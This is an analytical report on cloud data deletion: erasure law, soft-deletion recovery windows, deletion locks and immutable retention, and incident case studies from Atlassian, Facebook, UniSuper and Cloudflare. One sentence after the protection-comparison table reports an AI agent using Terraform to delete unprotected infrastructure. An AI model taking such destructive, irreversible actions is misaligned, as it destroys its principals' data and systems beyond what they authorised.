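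In the UK, an organization that receives an erasure request has one month to tell the person whether it has erased the data or refused, according to *Right to erasure*, guidance from the ICO, the country's data protection regulator. It can take two more months if the request is complex. Under the guidance, data may remain in backups for a while after it has gone from live systems. The organization must put that data "beyond use", meaning that it keeps the backup only until it is replaced on the regular schedule and doesn't use the data for any other purpose. It must also tell the person clearly what will happen to the backups.

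This guidance is about backups, but much of it also applies to soft deletion. If only a few administrators can restore the data and the service will destroy it on a fixed date, soft deletion closely resembles the arrangement the ICO describes. The resemblance is weaker if ordinary staff can browse the deleted records or if the recovery window has no end, as with S3 versioning without a cleanup rule.

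European regulators have not settled how long organizations may delay a purge. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a report by the board that coordinates these regulators, draws on 764 responses from organizations surveyed by 32 authorities. Half of the responding authorities raised concerns about how organizations delete personal data from backups. The board said it might issue guidance on what "without undue delay" means for backups. One organization's system moves expired personal data to a separate place that employees cannot access and permanently erases it a month later, an approach the board described as "interesting". This is very similar to soft deletion with a 30-day window, but the board's comment is not a ruling that the delay is lawful.

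The maximum penalty is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fines described by the EDPB were much smaller and punished more basic failures. The Dutch authority fined one organization €6,000 for ignoring removal requests and having no method for handling them. A Finnish parking company had to pay €70,000, partly for keeping personal data it no longer needed.

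Restoring data can also undo an erasure. If the online shop erases a customer's details at their request on Tuesday and restores Monday's backup on Wednesday, the details come back. The EDPB says organizations that leave personal data in backups should keep track of erasure requests and carry them out again on restored systems.

Individual Google products can choose their own recovery periods as long as they fit within the 180-day deletion timeline described earlier (Google Cloud, 2018). Google aims to mark data as deleted within 24 hours of a request. The time it allows for clearing active systems is typically enough for two major rounds of the background process that removes deleted data. Google keeps copying data into backups until it is gone from the active systems, so a longer recovery period puts the data into later backups, which expire later. The timeline dates from 2018, before Cloud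 Storage offered customers soft-deletion windows of up to 90 days.

Customers who store personal data have to choose a recovery window before any deletion requests arrive. On Cloud Storage, an organization with a 90-day window cannot shorten it for one person's files after deleting them, so the files will still exist two months after the UK's usual deadline for a reply. Microsoft advises organizations that can't keep deleted vaults recoverable for long to choose a shorter window, but the minimum is seven days. Microsoft says even it cannot end the window early if purge protection is on.

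## Deletion protection flags, locks and purge protection

Soft deletion keeps data recoverable only if nobody with enough permissions purges it early. Deletion protection flags, resource locks and similar settings block delete requests instead of delaying them, but they have the same weakness, because an administrator can turn one off and immediately delete the resource. Purge protection and the strictest forms of immutable retention restrict administrators too, so nobody can remove the data early, even if the law requires its removal or someone stored it by mistake.

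### Flags on databases and virtual machines

When AWS introduced the deletion protection flag for RDS databases in September 2018, it turned the flag on by default only for databases that customers created in the dashboard with the "production" option. The flag is now on by default for every database created in the dashboard, but databases built from code may still lack it. Datadog, a monitoring company, has a rule that checks templates for CloudFormation, AWS's infrastructure-as-code service, and reports any in which the flag is missing or off.

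Turning off a database's deletion protection flag takes one command, and the database is then as easy to delete as any unprotected one. AWS notes that the change doesn't cause an outage, so people using the database won't notice it.

Turning off deletion protection leaves an entry in the account's logs. Elastic's *AWS RDS DB Instance or Cluster Deletion Protection Disabled* describes a rule that alerts on this change, because intruders may turn off the flag before destroying data. Each time the rule runs, it searches the last six minutes of logs. That may be quick enough to catch someone working by hand, but a script can send the delete request seconds after turning off the flag.

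AWS has separate permissions for modifying and deleting a database, so a script that can delete but not modify cannot turn off the deletion protection flag. However, the modify permission also covers routine changes such as resizing, so maintenance scripts often need it.

Amazon Aurora stores data in a cluster, which programs access through separate servers called instances. Deletion protection prevents customers from deleting the cluster, but they can still delete its last instance. The database then goes offline, but the data remains and becomes available again when a customer adds a new instance.

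AWS and Google Cloud have similar flags for virtual machines, which are off unless someone turns them on.

### Terraform's `prevent_destroy`

Terraform has its own protection setting, `prevent_destroy`, which developers add to a resource's block in the configuration file. According to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*, Terraform then rejects with an error any plan that would destroy the resource, including one from `terraform destroy`. The setting is especially useful against accidental replacement. Terraform can't make some changes to an existing resource, so it deletes the resource and creates a new one. A replacement database could be empty.

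The setting doesn't prevent deletion when someone removes the resource's whole block from the configuration file, because Terraform doesn't record the setting in its state file. A developer who only wants Terraform to stop managing a database can configure a `removed` block to do that without destroying the database.

Anyone who can edit the Terraform configuration can remove the setting. It doesn't block requests sent outside Terraform, so a colleague can still delete the database from the dashboard unless the provider's own deletion protection flag is on.

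HashiCorp advises using `prevent_destroy` sparingly because it also blocks legitimate changes. Developers have to write its value directly into the file, so they can't use a variable to turn it on for production and off for a test copy built from the same configuration.

### Azure resource locks

Azure customers can lock a subscription, a resource group or a single resource. Microsoft's *Lock your Azure resources to protect your infrastructure* describes two types of lock. A delete lock allows changes but not deletion, while a read-only lock blocks both. Everything inside a locked subscription or group inherits the lock, including resources added later.

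Locks help prevent cascading deletes. If one resource in a group has a delete lock, Azure rejects any request to delete the group and leaves all of its resources in place.

A lock applies to every user, but people with the Owner or User Access Administrator role can remove it. The common Contributor role lets people create and delete resources but not remove locks, so a cleanup script with that role cannot delete a locked resource. A script running as an owner can remove the lock first and then delete the resource.

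Locks apply only to requests that go through Azure's Resource Manager. Programs can also send requests directly to a storage or database service, and those bypass the lock. For example, if a storage account is locked, an API call to delete a file share (a shared folder) fails through Resource Manager but succeeds when sent directly to the storage service. Similarly, a read-only lock on a database server doesn't stop anyone from deleting the data inside.

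Locks can also interfere with normal operations. Azure's backup service for virtual machines keeps up to 18 restore points and deletes old ones to make room. If someone puts a delete lock on the resource group that the service created for the restore points, the service can't delete old ones and new backups fail. A read-only lock on a resource group prevents everyone from starting or restarting the virtual machines in it.

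Customers can't remove some locks directly. Azure Databricks, a data analysis service, keeps its infrastructure in a resource group with a lock that the service owns. Attempts to delete the group or its lock fail, but deleting the Databricks service also deletes the group.

Resource locks do not prevent a user from canceling an Azure subscription. After a cancellation, Microsoft deactivates the subscription's resources and permanently deletes them only after a waiting period.

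### Google Cloud liens

A lien blocks the deletion of a Google Cloud project until someone removes it. According to Google Cloud's *Protect projects with liens*, this is the only action a lien can block. People can still delete the databases and files inside the project.

Google Cloud places some liens automatically. For example, if a customer allows resources in other projects to use a project's service accounts (identities that programs use), Google Cloud adds a lien to that project, since deleting it could break those resources.

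Removing a lien takes one command. Google Cloud's *Resource Manager roles and permissions* lists separate roles for deleting projects and for modifying liens, so an organization can give them to different people. But project owners can do both, and anyone who creates a project automatically becomes its owner. A lien that a developer places on their own project therefore protects it from a careless command, but not from an intruder who takes over the developer's account.

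### Purge protection

Microsoft suggests giving the delete and purge permissions for Azure Key Vault to different people, so that no one person can destroy a key immediately. However, subscription owners can generally purge a deleted vault, as can anyone with the Key Vault Purge Operator role.

Purge protection prevents everyone from permanently deleting a soft-deleted vault or its contents before the retention period ends. According to Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault recovery management with soft delete and purge protection*, neither administrators nor Microsoft can override the setting or turn it off. Microsoft presents soft deletion as a defense against accidents and purge protection as a defense against malicious insiders.

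Unlike a flag or a lock, purge protection doesn't block the original delete request, so programs that depend on the vault still stop working immediately. A production vault could therefore use both a resource lock to prevent an outage from accidental deletion and purge protection to prevent permanent loss if someone removes the lock and deletes the vault.

### Immutable retention

Azure and AWS let customers set a period during which nobody can change or delete a stored file. Both companies market this feature partly to financial firms, which must keep certain records in unalterable form under US rules. The feature also protects backups from deletion, but how well depends on the mode the customer chooses.

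On Azure, a retention policy can last from one day to 400 years and starts unlocked for testing. While the policy is unlocked, users with the right permission can shorten or delete it. Once someone locks it, nobody can shorten or delete it, but users can still extend it. Microsoft recommends locking policies promptly, typically within 24 hours.

Microsoft's *Container-level write once, read many (WORM) policies for immutable blob data* explains that an Azure storage account cannot be deleted if any of its containers (the equivalent of buckets) has a locked policy, but that unlocked policies do not protect the account.

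AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two lock modes in Amazon S3, governance and compliance. In governance mode, users with a special permission can delete a protected file if their request includes an instruction to bypass the lock. The dashboard includes this instruction by default, so an administrator with the permission can delete a protected file there without asking for an override. Through the API, the administrator would have to add the instruction explicitly.

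In compliance mode, nobody can delete the file or shorten its retention period, not even the root user, the most powerful identity in an AWS account. The only way to delete the file early is to delete the entire account.

Both companies also offer legal holds, which protect files without a set end date. Users with the right permission can remove a hold at any time, so a legal hold is closer to a deletion protection flag than to compliance mode.

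Retention periods normally start when someone stores a file, whereas soft-deletion windows start when someone deletes it. If the retention period is *R* days and the file is *a* days old, it has *R* − *a* days of protection left. Suppose the online shop backs up its `orders` database every night and locks each backup for 30 days. An intruder who tried to delete everything would leave 30 backups intact, and the newest would stay locked for almost another month. If the intruder also stopped new backups and nobody noticed for 10 days, 20 would still be locked. But a product photo stored last year with the same 30-day lock would no longer be protected.

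AWS offers variable retention for files like the photo. The shop places a hold on the photo and sets a duration, such as 30 days. The photo stays protected while the hold is on and for 30 days after someone releases the hold. In compliance mode, even an administrator who releases the hold has to wait out the 30 days. AWS suggests using variable retention to create a recovery window against ransomware and accidental deletion.

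Even in S3 Object Lock's compliance mode, an ordinary delete request can hide a file behind a delete marker. If this happened to the photos on a shop's website, the site would stop showing them until someone deleted the markers.

Immutable retention is also unsuitable for data that has to keep changing. Microsoft discourages using it for the disks of running virtual machines because it can block writes. The shop can therefore make its database backups immutable, but not the live database.

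### When nobody can delete the data

The strictest protections still apply when someone sets them by mistake. In *how to delete a Immutable blob storage which is delete-protected*, Saini (2025) asked Microsoft's support forum how to remove files under a locked policy. The answer was to wait for the retention period to end.

That could take longer than a lifetime. *Are objects under compliance mode with retention period deletable*, a discussion on AWS's re:Post support forum, raises the case of a bucket with a default compliance-mode retention period of 100 years. At the price used earlier of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, each terabyte stored there by mistake would cost $240 a year, or $24,000 over the century. The owner could stop paying only by closing the AWS account and losing everything else in it. Keeping locked backups in a separate account would make closing the account less disruptive.

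Locked retention can conflict with the duty to erase personal data. If a customer asks a shop to delete their details and the right to erasure applies, the shop cannot remove them from a locked backup until the retention period ends. A shorter period reduces this problem but gives the shop less time to discover an attack.

DoiT, a cloud consultancy, argues for blocking Object Lock where a company doesn't need it. A less drastic option is to limit the retention periods users can choose, which AWS allows through a bucket's access policy. For example, a company could allow 30-day locks and reject any longer than 90 days.

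Once Azure customers enable retention for individual file versions across a storage account, they can't disable it, and Microsoft requires them to delete every container before deleting the account. Both restrictions apply even if no retention policy is in effect.

The protection still depends on the customer's contract with the provider. If a customer stops paying, Microsoft applies its normal terms for keeping data, even to files under an active retention policy.

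### How the protections compare

| Protection | Blocks or delays deletion | Who can lift it | On by default | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDS deletion protection flag | Blocks | Anyone allowed to modify the database | Yes, in the dashboard | The database as a whole, but not rows inside it |
| Terraform `prevent_destroy` | Blocks, within Terraform only | Anyone who can edit the configuration | No | The resource, but not its contents |
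| Azure resource lock | Blocks | Owners and User Access Administrators | No | The resource, but not data deleted directly through its service |
| Google Cloud lien | Blocks | Project owners and people with the lien role | Only in some cases | The project, but not the resources inside it |
| Key Vault purge protection | Delays | Nobody | No | The vault and its contents |
| Azure retention policy, unlocked | Blocks until a set date | Anyone allowed to change the policy | No | Files |
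| Azure retention policy, locked | Blocks until a set date | Nobody | No | Files and the storage account |
| S3 governance mode | Blocks until a set date | Anyone with the bypass permission | No | Individual versions of files |
| S3 compliance mode | Blocks until a set date | Nobody, short of deleting the AWS account | No | Individual versions of files |

Most of these protections are off until someone turns them on, and there seem to be no public figures on how many accounts leave them off. Security companies publish rules for finding unprotected resources, such as Tenable's *8.3.5 Ensure 'Purge protection' is set to 'Enabled'*, which checks key vaults. Such rules suggest that missing protection is a familiar problem, but they don't show how common it is. Companies also disagree about its importance. Datadog rates a missing RDS flag as low severity, although it warns of irreversible data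 loss. Leaving protection off can be harmful, as it was when an AI agent used Terraform to delete infrastructure that had no deletion protection flags.

### How the protections fared against Storm-0501

The Storm-0501 extortion attack tested several of these protections against an intruder with full administrative control. Microsoft reported in August 2025 that the group took over an account with the highest administrative role and made itself an owner of all the Azure subscriptions it could reach. It then studied the victim's defenses, including resource locks and retention policies, before copying data out and starting to delete it in bulk.

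Locks and retention policies initially blocked some of the deletions. As owners, the intruders were able to remove many of these protections, and then destroyed both data and backups. The protections slowed them down, but Microsoft doesn't say by how much or whether the delay helped the defenders.

Some of the retention policies stayed in place. Microsoft doesn't explain why, but Azure's rules suggest that these policies were locked and that the ones the intruders removed were not. If so, the victim might have saved more data by locking the rest, which costs nothing extra but can't be undone.

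Soft deletion kept the key that the intruders had used to encrypt the remaining files recoverable after they deleted it. An owner can often purge a deleted key early, but according to Microsoft's documentation, Azure Storage requires purge protection on the vaults it works with. The intruders therefore probably couldn't shorten the recovery window.

A protection guards against mistakes but not against a determined actor if whoever sends the delete request can also remove it. Someone who tries to delete the wrong database sees an error and has a chance to stop. The Storm-0501 intruders saw similar errors and removed the protections. A cleanup script that always turns off deletion protection before deleting a database would bypass the flag just as easily, even though its author meant no harm.

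Microsoft still recommends resource locks against malicious as well as accidental deletion, alongside immutable storage and purge protection. Locks can stop an intruder whose account lacks permission to remove them, but they offer little protection once the intruder can grant itself that permission, as this group did by making itself an owner.

Recovering all the files would not have ended the extortion, because the intruders had their own copy. They contacted the victim on Microsoft Teams from one of the compromised accounts and demanded a ransom.

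## What the record shows about operator and script errors

Recovery windows should work better against accidents than against intruders such as Storm-0501, because an operator who deletes something by mistake usually has no reason to remove the protections. The available evidence supports this, but most of it comes from a few companies describing their own incidents.

### Why rescues are hard to count

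Public incident reports cover a much larger share of the failures than of the successful recoveries. A company has little reason to write about data it restored within the recovery window, but customers demand an explanation when they lose data or can't work for days. Nobody can therefore calculate a success rate for recovery windows from these reports.

InfoQ's *Analyzing Incident Data across Organizations* reports few near misses in the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), a public collection that then held more than 1,800 reports from almost 600 organizations. Near misses are incidents that needed intervention but had no noticeable effect on customers, such as the deletion of a database that someone restores before customers notice. The VOID researchers suggest that the database has few of them because they are harder to detect, companies don't start a formal review for them, and publicity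 could hurt a company's image.

Atlassian (2022), which makes the workplace tools Jira and Confluence, says it regularly rolls back data for customers who accidentally delete their own, though it doesn't say how often. It mentions this in passing in a long report, which it published because a much larger deletion had cut off hundreds of customers from their work.

Public reports can also mislead readers about causes. Only about a quarter of the VOID reports identify a root cause, according to InfoQ. Investigators who reduce a complicated failure to one cause tend to call it "operator error", which can obscure the fact that a tool accepted a dangerous request or that a review missed it.

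### How often operators cause failures

Internal records give a fuller picture than public reports. *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?* (Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson, 2003) examines several months of problem reports from three large internet services. Operator error was the leading cause of user-visible failures at two of them. Hardware and software faults were more common, but spare machines usually hid them from users. Spare machines were much less effective at hiding operator errors, because operators tend to change files that affect all or much of the service. Operator errors also often took much longer to repair.

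More than half of the operator errors behind these failures were configuration errors. A recovery window for deleted data would not correct a wrong setting, so it can help with only some operator errors. Oppenheimer and colleagues don't count deletions separately, so the share it could help with is unknown.

The study describes one irreversible deletion, which destroyed part of its source material. One of the services kept its problem-tracking database on one machine and copied it to a second machine every night. Its tape backups had not run for a year and a half, but staff gave the problem low priority because they still had the second copy. One evening, the disk holding the main copy failed, and before anyone noticed, an operator wiped and reinstalled the second machine.

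A confirmation prompt would probably not have helped, because the operator meant to wipe that machine and didn't know it held the last copy. If the system had kept the old contents for even a few days, staff could have recovered the database once they discovered the disk failure.

### Google's 19 recoveries

In a study of 19 of its own data recoveries, Google found that the most common user-visible losses came from software bugs that deleted data or broke references between records. A broken reference might leave a photo album listing a picture that the application can no longer find. Google adds that the most devastating sudden deletions come from developers who work on deletion code, especially for batch jobs, without knowing the existing system well.

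A batch job processes a large amount of data in one run, so a small error can do a lot of damage. *Reliable Data Processing with Minimal Toil* (Coucke, Sodt and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a job that removes data from accounts after 60 days of inactivity. If one value in its selection rule is wrong, the job could remove every user's data.

Google calls soft deletion an effective defense against accidental deletion. It reports that soft deletion saved users of Blobstore, one of its storage systems, from much worse losses "on multiple occasions", and that the burden on support staff would be untenable without it in Google's most popular productivity applications. These reports from an experienced company are useful, but they don't include how many restores succeeded or failed. The 19 recoveries are a small sample and exclude any loss that nobody noticed or tried to repair.

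Google's advice on the length of the recovery window is based on its finding that people report or detect most account hijackings and data integrity problems within 60 days. "Most" could mean 55% or 95%, and Google doesn't say how many problems people find in the first week. The finding therefore gives more reason to avoid windows much longer than 60 days than to accept the seven-day default in Google's Cloud Storage. Some of the hardest recoveries in the study began months after the faulty software was released, too late for even a 60-day window to cover the earliest deletions.

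### How Atlassian deleted 883 sites

Atlassian's account of its April 2022 outage describes a script error in unusual detail. The company had built the functions of an app called Insight into one of its main products and wanted to remove the old standalone app from customers' sites. A site holds all the Atlassian products that a customer uses at one web address.

At Atlassian, one team asked another to run an existing deletion script. The requesting team was supposed to supply the IDs of the app on each site, but it supplied the IDs of the sites themselves. The deletion API accepted both kinds of ID and deleted whatever the ID referred to, without warning the operator whether that was an app or a site.

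Atlassian had reviewed and tested the script. The reviewers checked which API call the script made and how, but not what the IDs referred to. Tests on a separate system couldn't reveal the mistake because the IDs didn't exist there. The script then ran successfully on 30 real sites, but those IDs were correct because Atlassian had collected them before the misunderstanding.

On April 5, the script started on the next list at 07:38 UTC. By 08:01 it had deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers. Atlassian's monitoring didn't raise an alarm, because the deletions went through a standard process.

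The first customer opened a support ticket at 07:46, while the script was still running. If the script deleted sites at an even pace, it had removed about 300 by then and had almost 600 left. Atlassian began its major incident process at 08:17 and confirmed the cause at 08:53, 75 minutes after the first deletion.

The script also deleted site addresses and administrators' contact details. Most affected customers then couldn't use the normal support form, which required a valid site address. Atlassian took days to assemble a reliable list of contacts from billing systems, old support tickets and other sources.

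### Why rebuilding the sites took two weeks

Atlassian kept backups for 30 days and could restore a database to any point in that period. It restored most customers' data to a point five minutes before the deletion, which limited the loss to five minutes of data. It mistakenly restored some databases for 57 customers to an earlier point but later recovered the missing data. The first customers regained access on April 8 and the last by April 18.

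Atlassian had good backups, but the restoration was still slow. Each database held data from many customers, most of whom were still using it, so Atlassian couldn't roll back a whole database. Staff had to extract the affected customers' data from the backups and put it into the live systems. They had done this for individual sites before but had no automated way to do it for hundreds of sites with several products each.

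The first method began by creating a new site to replace each deleted one. The new site had new identifiers, while records throughout Atlassian's systems still contained the old ones. Staff therefore had to:

1. create the site and its licenses, and move it to the right region;
2. restore its settings, users and permissions, and match them to the new identifiers;
3. restore the main databases and reconnect attachments;
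4. update the identifiers across Atlassian's other services and in apps made by other companies;
5. check the site and ask the customer to check it too.

The full process had about 70 steps, and staff had to do most of them in order. Atlassian estimated that restoring everyone this way would take three weeks.

On April 9, engineers proposed re-creating the deleted records with their original identifiers. This removed more than half of the steps, including coordination with every outside app developer, and let staff do many of the remaining steps in parallel.

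| | New identifiers | Original identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | About 70 | More than 30 |
| Time needed | About 48 hours per batch of sites | About 12 hours per site |
| Sites restored | 112 | 771 |
| Share of affected users | 53% | About 47% |
| Dates | April 5 to 14 | April 14 to 17 |

The deleted identifiers explain only part of the difference. By the time staff used the second method, they had more practice and better automation, and the remaining sites had far fewer users on average. But Atlassian's description shows that much of the early work came from replacing identifiers that the script had deleted.

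### What a recovery window would have changed

Soft deletion would not have prevented the outage. Customers would still have had to wait for someone to connect their complaints to the script, which took Atlassian over an hour.

But reversing the deletion would have been much simpler. The customers' data would still have been in the live databases with its original identifiers, so staff would not have needed to extract it from backups or update references to it. Staff would also still have had the customers' contact details. Atlassian doesn't estimate how long a reversal would have taken, but hours or a few days seems more plausible than two weeks.

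That estimate assumes that every service holding part of a site used soft deletion and could restore its part in the right order. If soft deletion had covered only the main databases, staff would still have had to rebuild users, permissions and connections to other apps. Atlassian promised to introduce soft deletion across all its systems and to test restoring deleted data before running any deletion on customers' sites.

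Simpler checks could have prevented most or all of the damage. If the API had required the operator to specify whether to delete an app or a site, it could have rejected the mismatched IDs. A trial on a few sites from the new list would have exposed the mistake after a few deletions instead of 883.

Atlassian blocked bulk site deletions immediately after the incident. It later said it had restricted site deletion to the services that needed it, such as its customer support systems. It then announced Site Delayed Deletion, which would suspend a site for 14 days before deleting it. According to Atlassian, users can't open the site during that time, but its administrators see a status notice and can ask Atlassian to restore it.

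Suspending a site before deleting it warns people in the same way as disabling an encryption key before destroying it. A fourteen-day suspension would have been ample in April 2022, when the first complaint arrived after eight minutes. It might be too short for a site that nobody opens for a month, and many of the sites that the script deleted were inactive, free or small.

### Facebook's restoration logs

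*DELF* (Cohn-Gordon, Damaskinos and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that carries out deletions for Facebook, Instagram and Facebook's dating service. As it deletes each item, the system copies it to a restoration log and keeps the copy for 90 days. To reverse a deletion, it works through the log backwards, restoring a photo's image file, for example, before the entry that refers to it.

The researchers, most of whom worked at Facebook, examined all 21 incidents between February and December 2019 in which staff used these logs to recover wrongly deleted data. They report only one incident with significant data loss in the period they investigated. They don't make clear whether it was one of the 21. Either way, about 95% of the incidents ended without significant loss. This figure covers one company with an elaborate recovery system, and it can't include deletions that nobody noticed.

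One of the rescues followed a script error much like Atlassian's. In April 2019, a Facebook developer ran a script to delete invalid records of users' devices. The script checked the records in batches, but a bug made it delete a whole batch whenever it found one invalid record. It deleted about 100 million records, which made it harder for people to log in. Alerts revealed the problem the same day. One engineer supplied a list of the deleted records and another monitored the restoration, which took 12 hours.

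Another recovery involved about 17,000 Instagram photos. Developers had reused a link between discussions and photos without changing its deletion rule. When someone shared another person's photo in a new discussion and then deleted the discussion, Instagram deleted the original photo too. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues say the deleted photos included popular public ones with tens of millions of likes, comments and other interactions. Users reported the problem within 10 days, well within the recovery window.

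In 2018, Facebook had a much harder time recovering videos without these logs. A bug had deleted hundreds of millions of videos, and engineers had to search the backups of two storage systems that kept no record of which pieces belonged together. They couldn't recover everything, because the bug had been active for longer than Facebook kept its backups.

| Incident | Time until someone noticed | Source of the restored data | Time to restore | Result |
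|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook videos, 2018 | 100 days | Backups | 70 days, with more than 10 teams | Some permanent loss |
| Facebook device records, 2019 | Less than a day | Restoration log | 12 hours, with 2 engineers | No significant loss reported |
| Instagram photos, 2019 | Up to 10 days | Restoration log | About 10 days, with 2 engineers | No significant loss reported |
| Atlassian sites, 2022 | 8 minutes | Backups | Up to 14 days, with hundreds of staff | At most 5 minutes of data lost |

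The table suggests that purpose-built restoration logs save a lot of labor, but it covers only four incidents, and they involved very different data. A device record is much simpler to restore than a video or a customer's entire site.

After a single mass deletion, all the deleted data is recoverable until the window closes, and none is recoverable afterwards. When a fault keeps deleting data, some of it may still be recoverable even if the fault is discovered late. If the fault deletes data at a steady rate for *D* days before anyone notices, and each item stays recoverable for *W* days, the recoverable share is *W*/*D*, up to a maximum of 1. A company that discovers the fault after 100 days can recover about 90% of the deleted data with a 90-day window, but only 7% with a seven-day window.

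The one significant loss in Facebook's count came from a fault that deleted the wrong videos for two years before user reports exposed it. If those deletions happened at a steady rate, a 90-day log would cover only about 12% of them. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues conclude that some risk of loss remains even with usable logs and long-lasting backups.

Restoring old data can also create conflicts. If someone deletes an account and another person then registers the same phone number, Facebook's system should not restore the first account with that number. The system first restores the parts that an account depends on, and stops if one of them fails. An engineer then has to deal with the conflict.

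### Undoing other mistakes

Recovery windows let operators reverse deletions, but researchers have also tried to build an undo function for other operator errors. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) presents one built for an email server. In its example, an operator sets up a spam filter incorrectly and the server loses legitimate mail. Restoring a backup would remove the bad filter but also erase all the mail that arrived after the backup.

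Their tool keeps a log of what users and incoming mail asked the server to do. After a mistake, the operator uses it in three stages:

1. Rewind: the tool returns the whole server, including its operating system, to a point before the mistake.
2. Repair: the operator corrects the filter or makes any other change needed.
3. Replay: the tool repeats the logged requests on the repaired server, which now delivers the mail it previously lost.

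The log records each request rather than its result, because replaying the results would bring back the original damage. Replay can still confuse people, for example when they have already read a message that the corrected filter now removes, so the tool has to detect such contradictions and compensate for them.

Soft deletion is much simpler than rewinding the whole system because an administrator can restore one mistakenly deleted file without undoing everyone else's work. But it can't recover mail that a misconfigured filter never delivered, and configuration errors were the most common kind of operator error in the three services that Oppenheimer and colleagues studied.

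Brown and Patterson found that their prototype slowed the server only slightly and could store days or weeks of logs on a single disk. This showed that the approach was practical, but they didn't measure how many real losses it would prevent. The study of the three internet services, which Patterson also worked on, didn't measure this either, because undo was not among the seven kinds of safeguard it tested against 40 failures at one service. It found that better testing of the live system would have helped with 26 of the 40.

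### The data that would settle the question

The best test would compare a service before and after it introduced a recovery window. GitLab may have the data for this. GitLab (2023) announced a change to delayed deletion for projects and groups on its paid plans, but not free accounts. GitLab's *Feedback issue* describes the delay as mandatory. Free accounts later received the same protection, and on July 10, 2025, GitLab extended the window from seven days to 30, according to Software Plaza's *Improving GitLab's deletion flow*.

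GitLab's design document *Group and project deletions* lists accidental permanent deletions and a heavy load of recovery requests among the problems with the old system, and predicts that the new one will significantly reduce support requests. A related GitLab proposal, *Enforce delayed deletion of user contributions upon user deletion*, uses a drop in requests to restore deleted groups and projects as its measure of success. GitLab doesn't appear to have published the number of requests before or after the change.

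With those numbers, GitLab could have compared changes in recovery requests from paid and free accounts while only paid accounts had the delay. The comparison would be imperfect because the two groups use the service differently, but it would account for anything that affected both. GitLab could also count how many restores since July 2025 took place between day 8 and day 30. Those restores would have been too late under the old window, although some customers may be taking longer because they have more time.

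To measure success more generally, a provider would need to record how many deletions people later tried to reverse and what share of those attempts succeeded. The attempts counted should include requests that arrive after the window has closed and those that fail because someone purged the data early. GitLab allows early purging too. Its *Delayed deletion of projects by default, to avoid catastrophes* includes an option to delete a project immediately after a second confirmation.

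Even this rate would leave out people who never discover their loss, which would make the window look more effective than it is. It would also count restores by people who had another backup or who had deleted something on purpose and changed their minds. The provider could identify many of these cases by asking a short question at the time of the restore. It could also record whether a person or a script sent the deletion request, since a script can delete far more before anyone reacts.

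In 2003, Oppenheimer and colleagues called for internet companies to publish failure data in a standard format, as the aviation industry does. Operators often filled in the companies' internal problem forms incorrectly, so the researchers had to read the written account of each problem to find out what had happened. Cloud providers could avoid much of this difficulty with deletions, because their systems can record delete and restore requests automatically. They could then publish monthly totals without identifying any customer.

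## When the deletion system itself fails

Every recovery window ends with a deletion job, an automated process that finds and destroys items due for removal. The window protects data only if someone who needs the data learns of the deletion in time and the job destroys the right items. In several large incidents since 2012, automated systems deleted items that nobody had asked them to delete.

### A timer nobody knew about

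In May 2024, Google Cloud's systems deleted the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members. The fund ran many of its systems in this private cloud, an isolated group of virtual machines hosted by Google Cloud. Its online services were inaccessible for nine days, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*.

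According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), the cause dated from early 2023, when Google operators set up the private cloud with an internal tool and left one parameter blank. The system applied a default fixed term of one year, which nobody knew about at the time, and deleted the private cloud when the year ended. Google Cloud notifies customers before deletions they request, but UniSuper hadn't requested this one, so it received no notice.

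In effect, UniSuper's private cloud was scheduled for deletion a year in advance, three times the longest wait Google Cloud allows for an encryption key. A warning email during that year would probably have saved it. But the private cloud ran normally until its deletion, whereas a key stops working as soon as someone schedules its destruction.

Google had retired the internal tool in late 2023, months before the deletion. Retiring it stopped operators from repeating the mistake but left the existing timer running. After the incident, Google Cloud manually reviewed every private cloud of this type for the same problem.

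UniSuper and Google Cloud said in a joint statement (UniSuper, 2024) that UniSuper had duplicates in two "geographies" and that the deletion removed both. Google Cloud later said the duplicates were in two zones within one region. Either way, they belonged to the same private cloud, so one deletion destroyed both.

Backups in Google's Cloud Storage survived, even though they were in the same region as the deleted private cloud, and UniSuper had more backups with another provider. Staff from both companies worked around the clock for several days to restore hundreds of virtual machines, databases and applications. Google Cloud lists soft deletion among its general safeguards but doesn't say whether it covered this private cloud, though the long rebuild suggests that it didn't.

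### When a blank means "everything"

Cloudflare carries internet traffic for other companies' websites and applications. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, and Cloudflare announces to other networks that it will accept traffic for those addresses. If Cloudflare withdraws an announcement, services at the addresses it covers become unreachable.

Removing a customer's prefix used to be a manual job. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new clean-up task that was supposed to fetch the prefixes awaiting deletion from Cloudflare's address system, then delete each one and the settings that link it to Cloudflare's products.

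The task's request included the parameter `pending_delete` but gave it no value. The server was written to return only the prefixes awaiting deletion if the parameter had a non-empty value, so it returned every prefix instead. It reported no error, and the task started deleting everything on the list.

Hochstein (2026) suggests in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* that the server expected something like `pending_delete=true`. The programmer who wrote the request apparently thought the parameter name alone was enough.

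The task began deleting prefixes at 17:56 UTC, and an engineer stopped it at 18:46. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306 customer prefixes, or roughly 22 a minute. At that rate, it would have removed the rest in another two and a half hours.

Some customers restored their own service by re-announcing their prefixes from the dashboard. Cloudflare restored about 800 prefixes at around 20:20. The other 300 or so took longer because they had also lost their product settings, which engineers had to resend to every machine at the edge of the network. Cloudflare says the outage lasted 6 hours and 7 minutes, but the first withdrawal and the final repair are 5 hours and 7 minutes apart in its own timeline.

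Cloudflare had tested the steps a customer would follow to remove a prefix, and those worked. It hadn't tested the case where the task made changes on its own, and the test data wasn't realistic enough to expose the mistake.

A missing value also took the online retailer Zalando offline in November 2022. *Tale of 'metadpata'* (Ocytko and Roccia, 2024) describes a background tool that sets up and removes the company's AWS accounts according to a configuration file. Someone accidentally typed an extra letter in "metadata", so the tool found no accounts in the file and began to decommission all of them.

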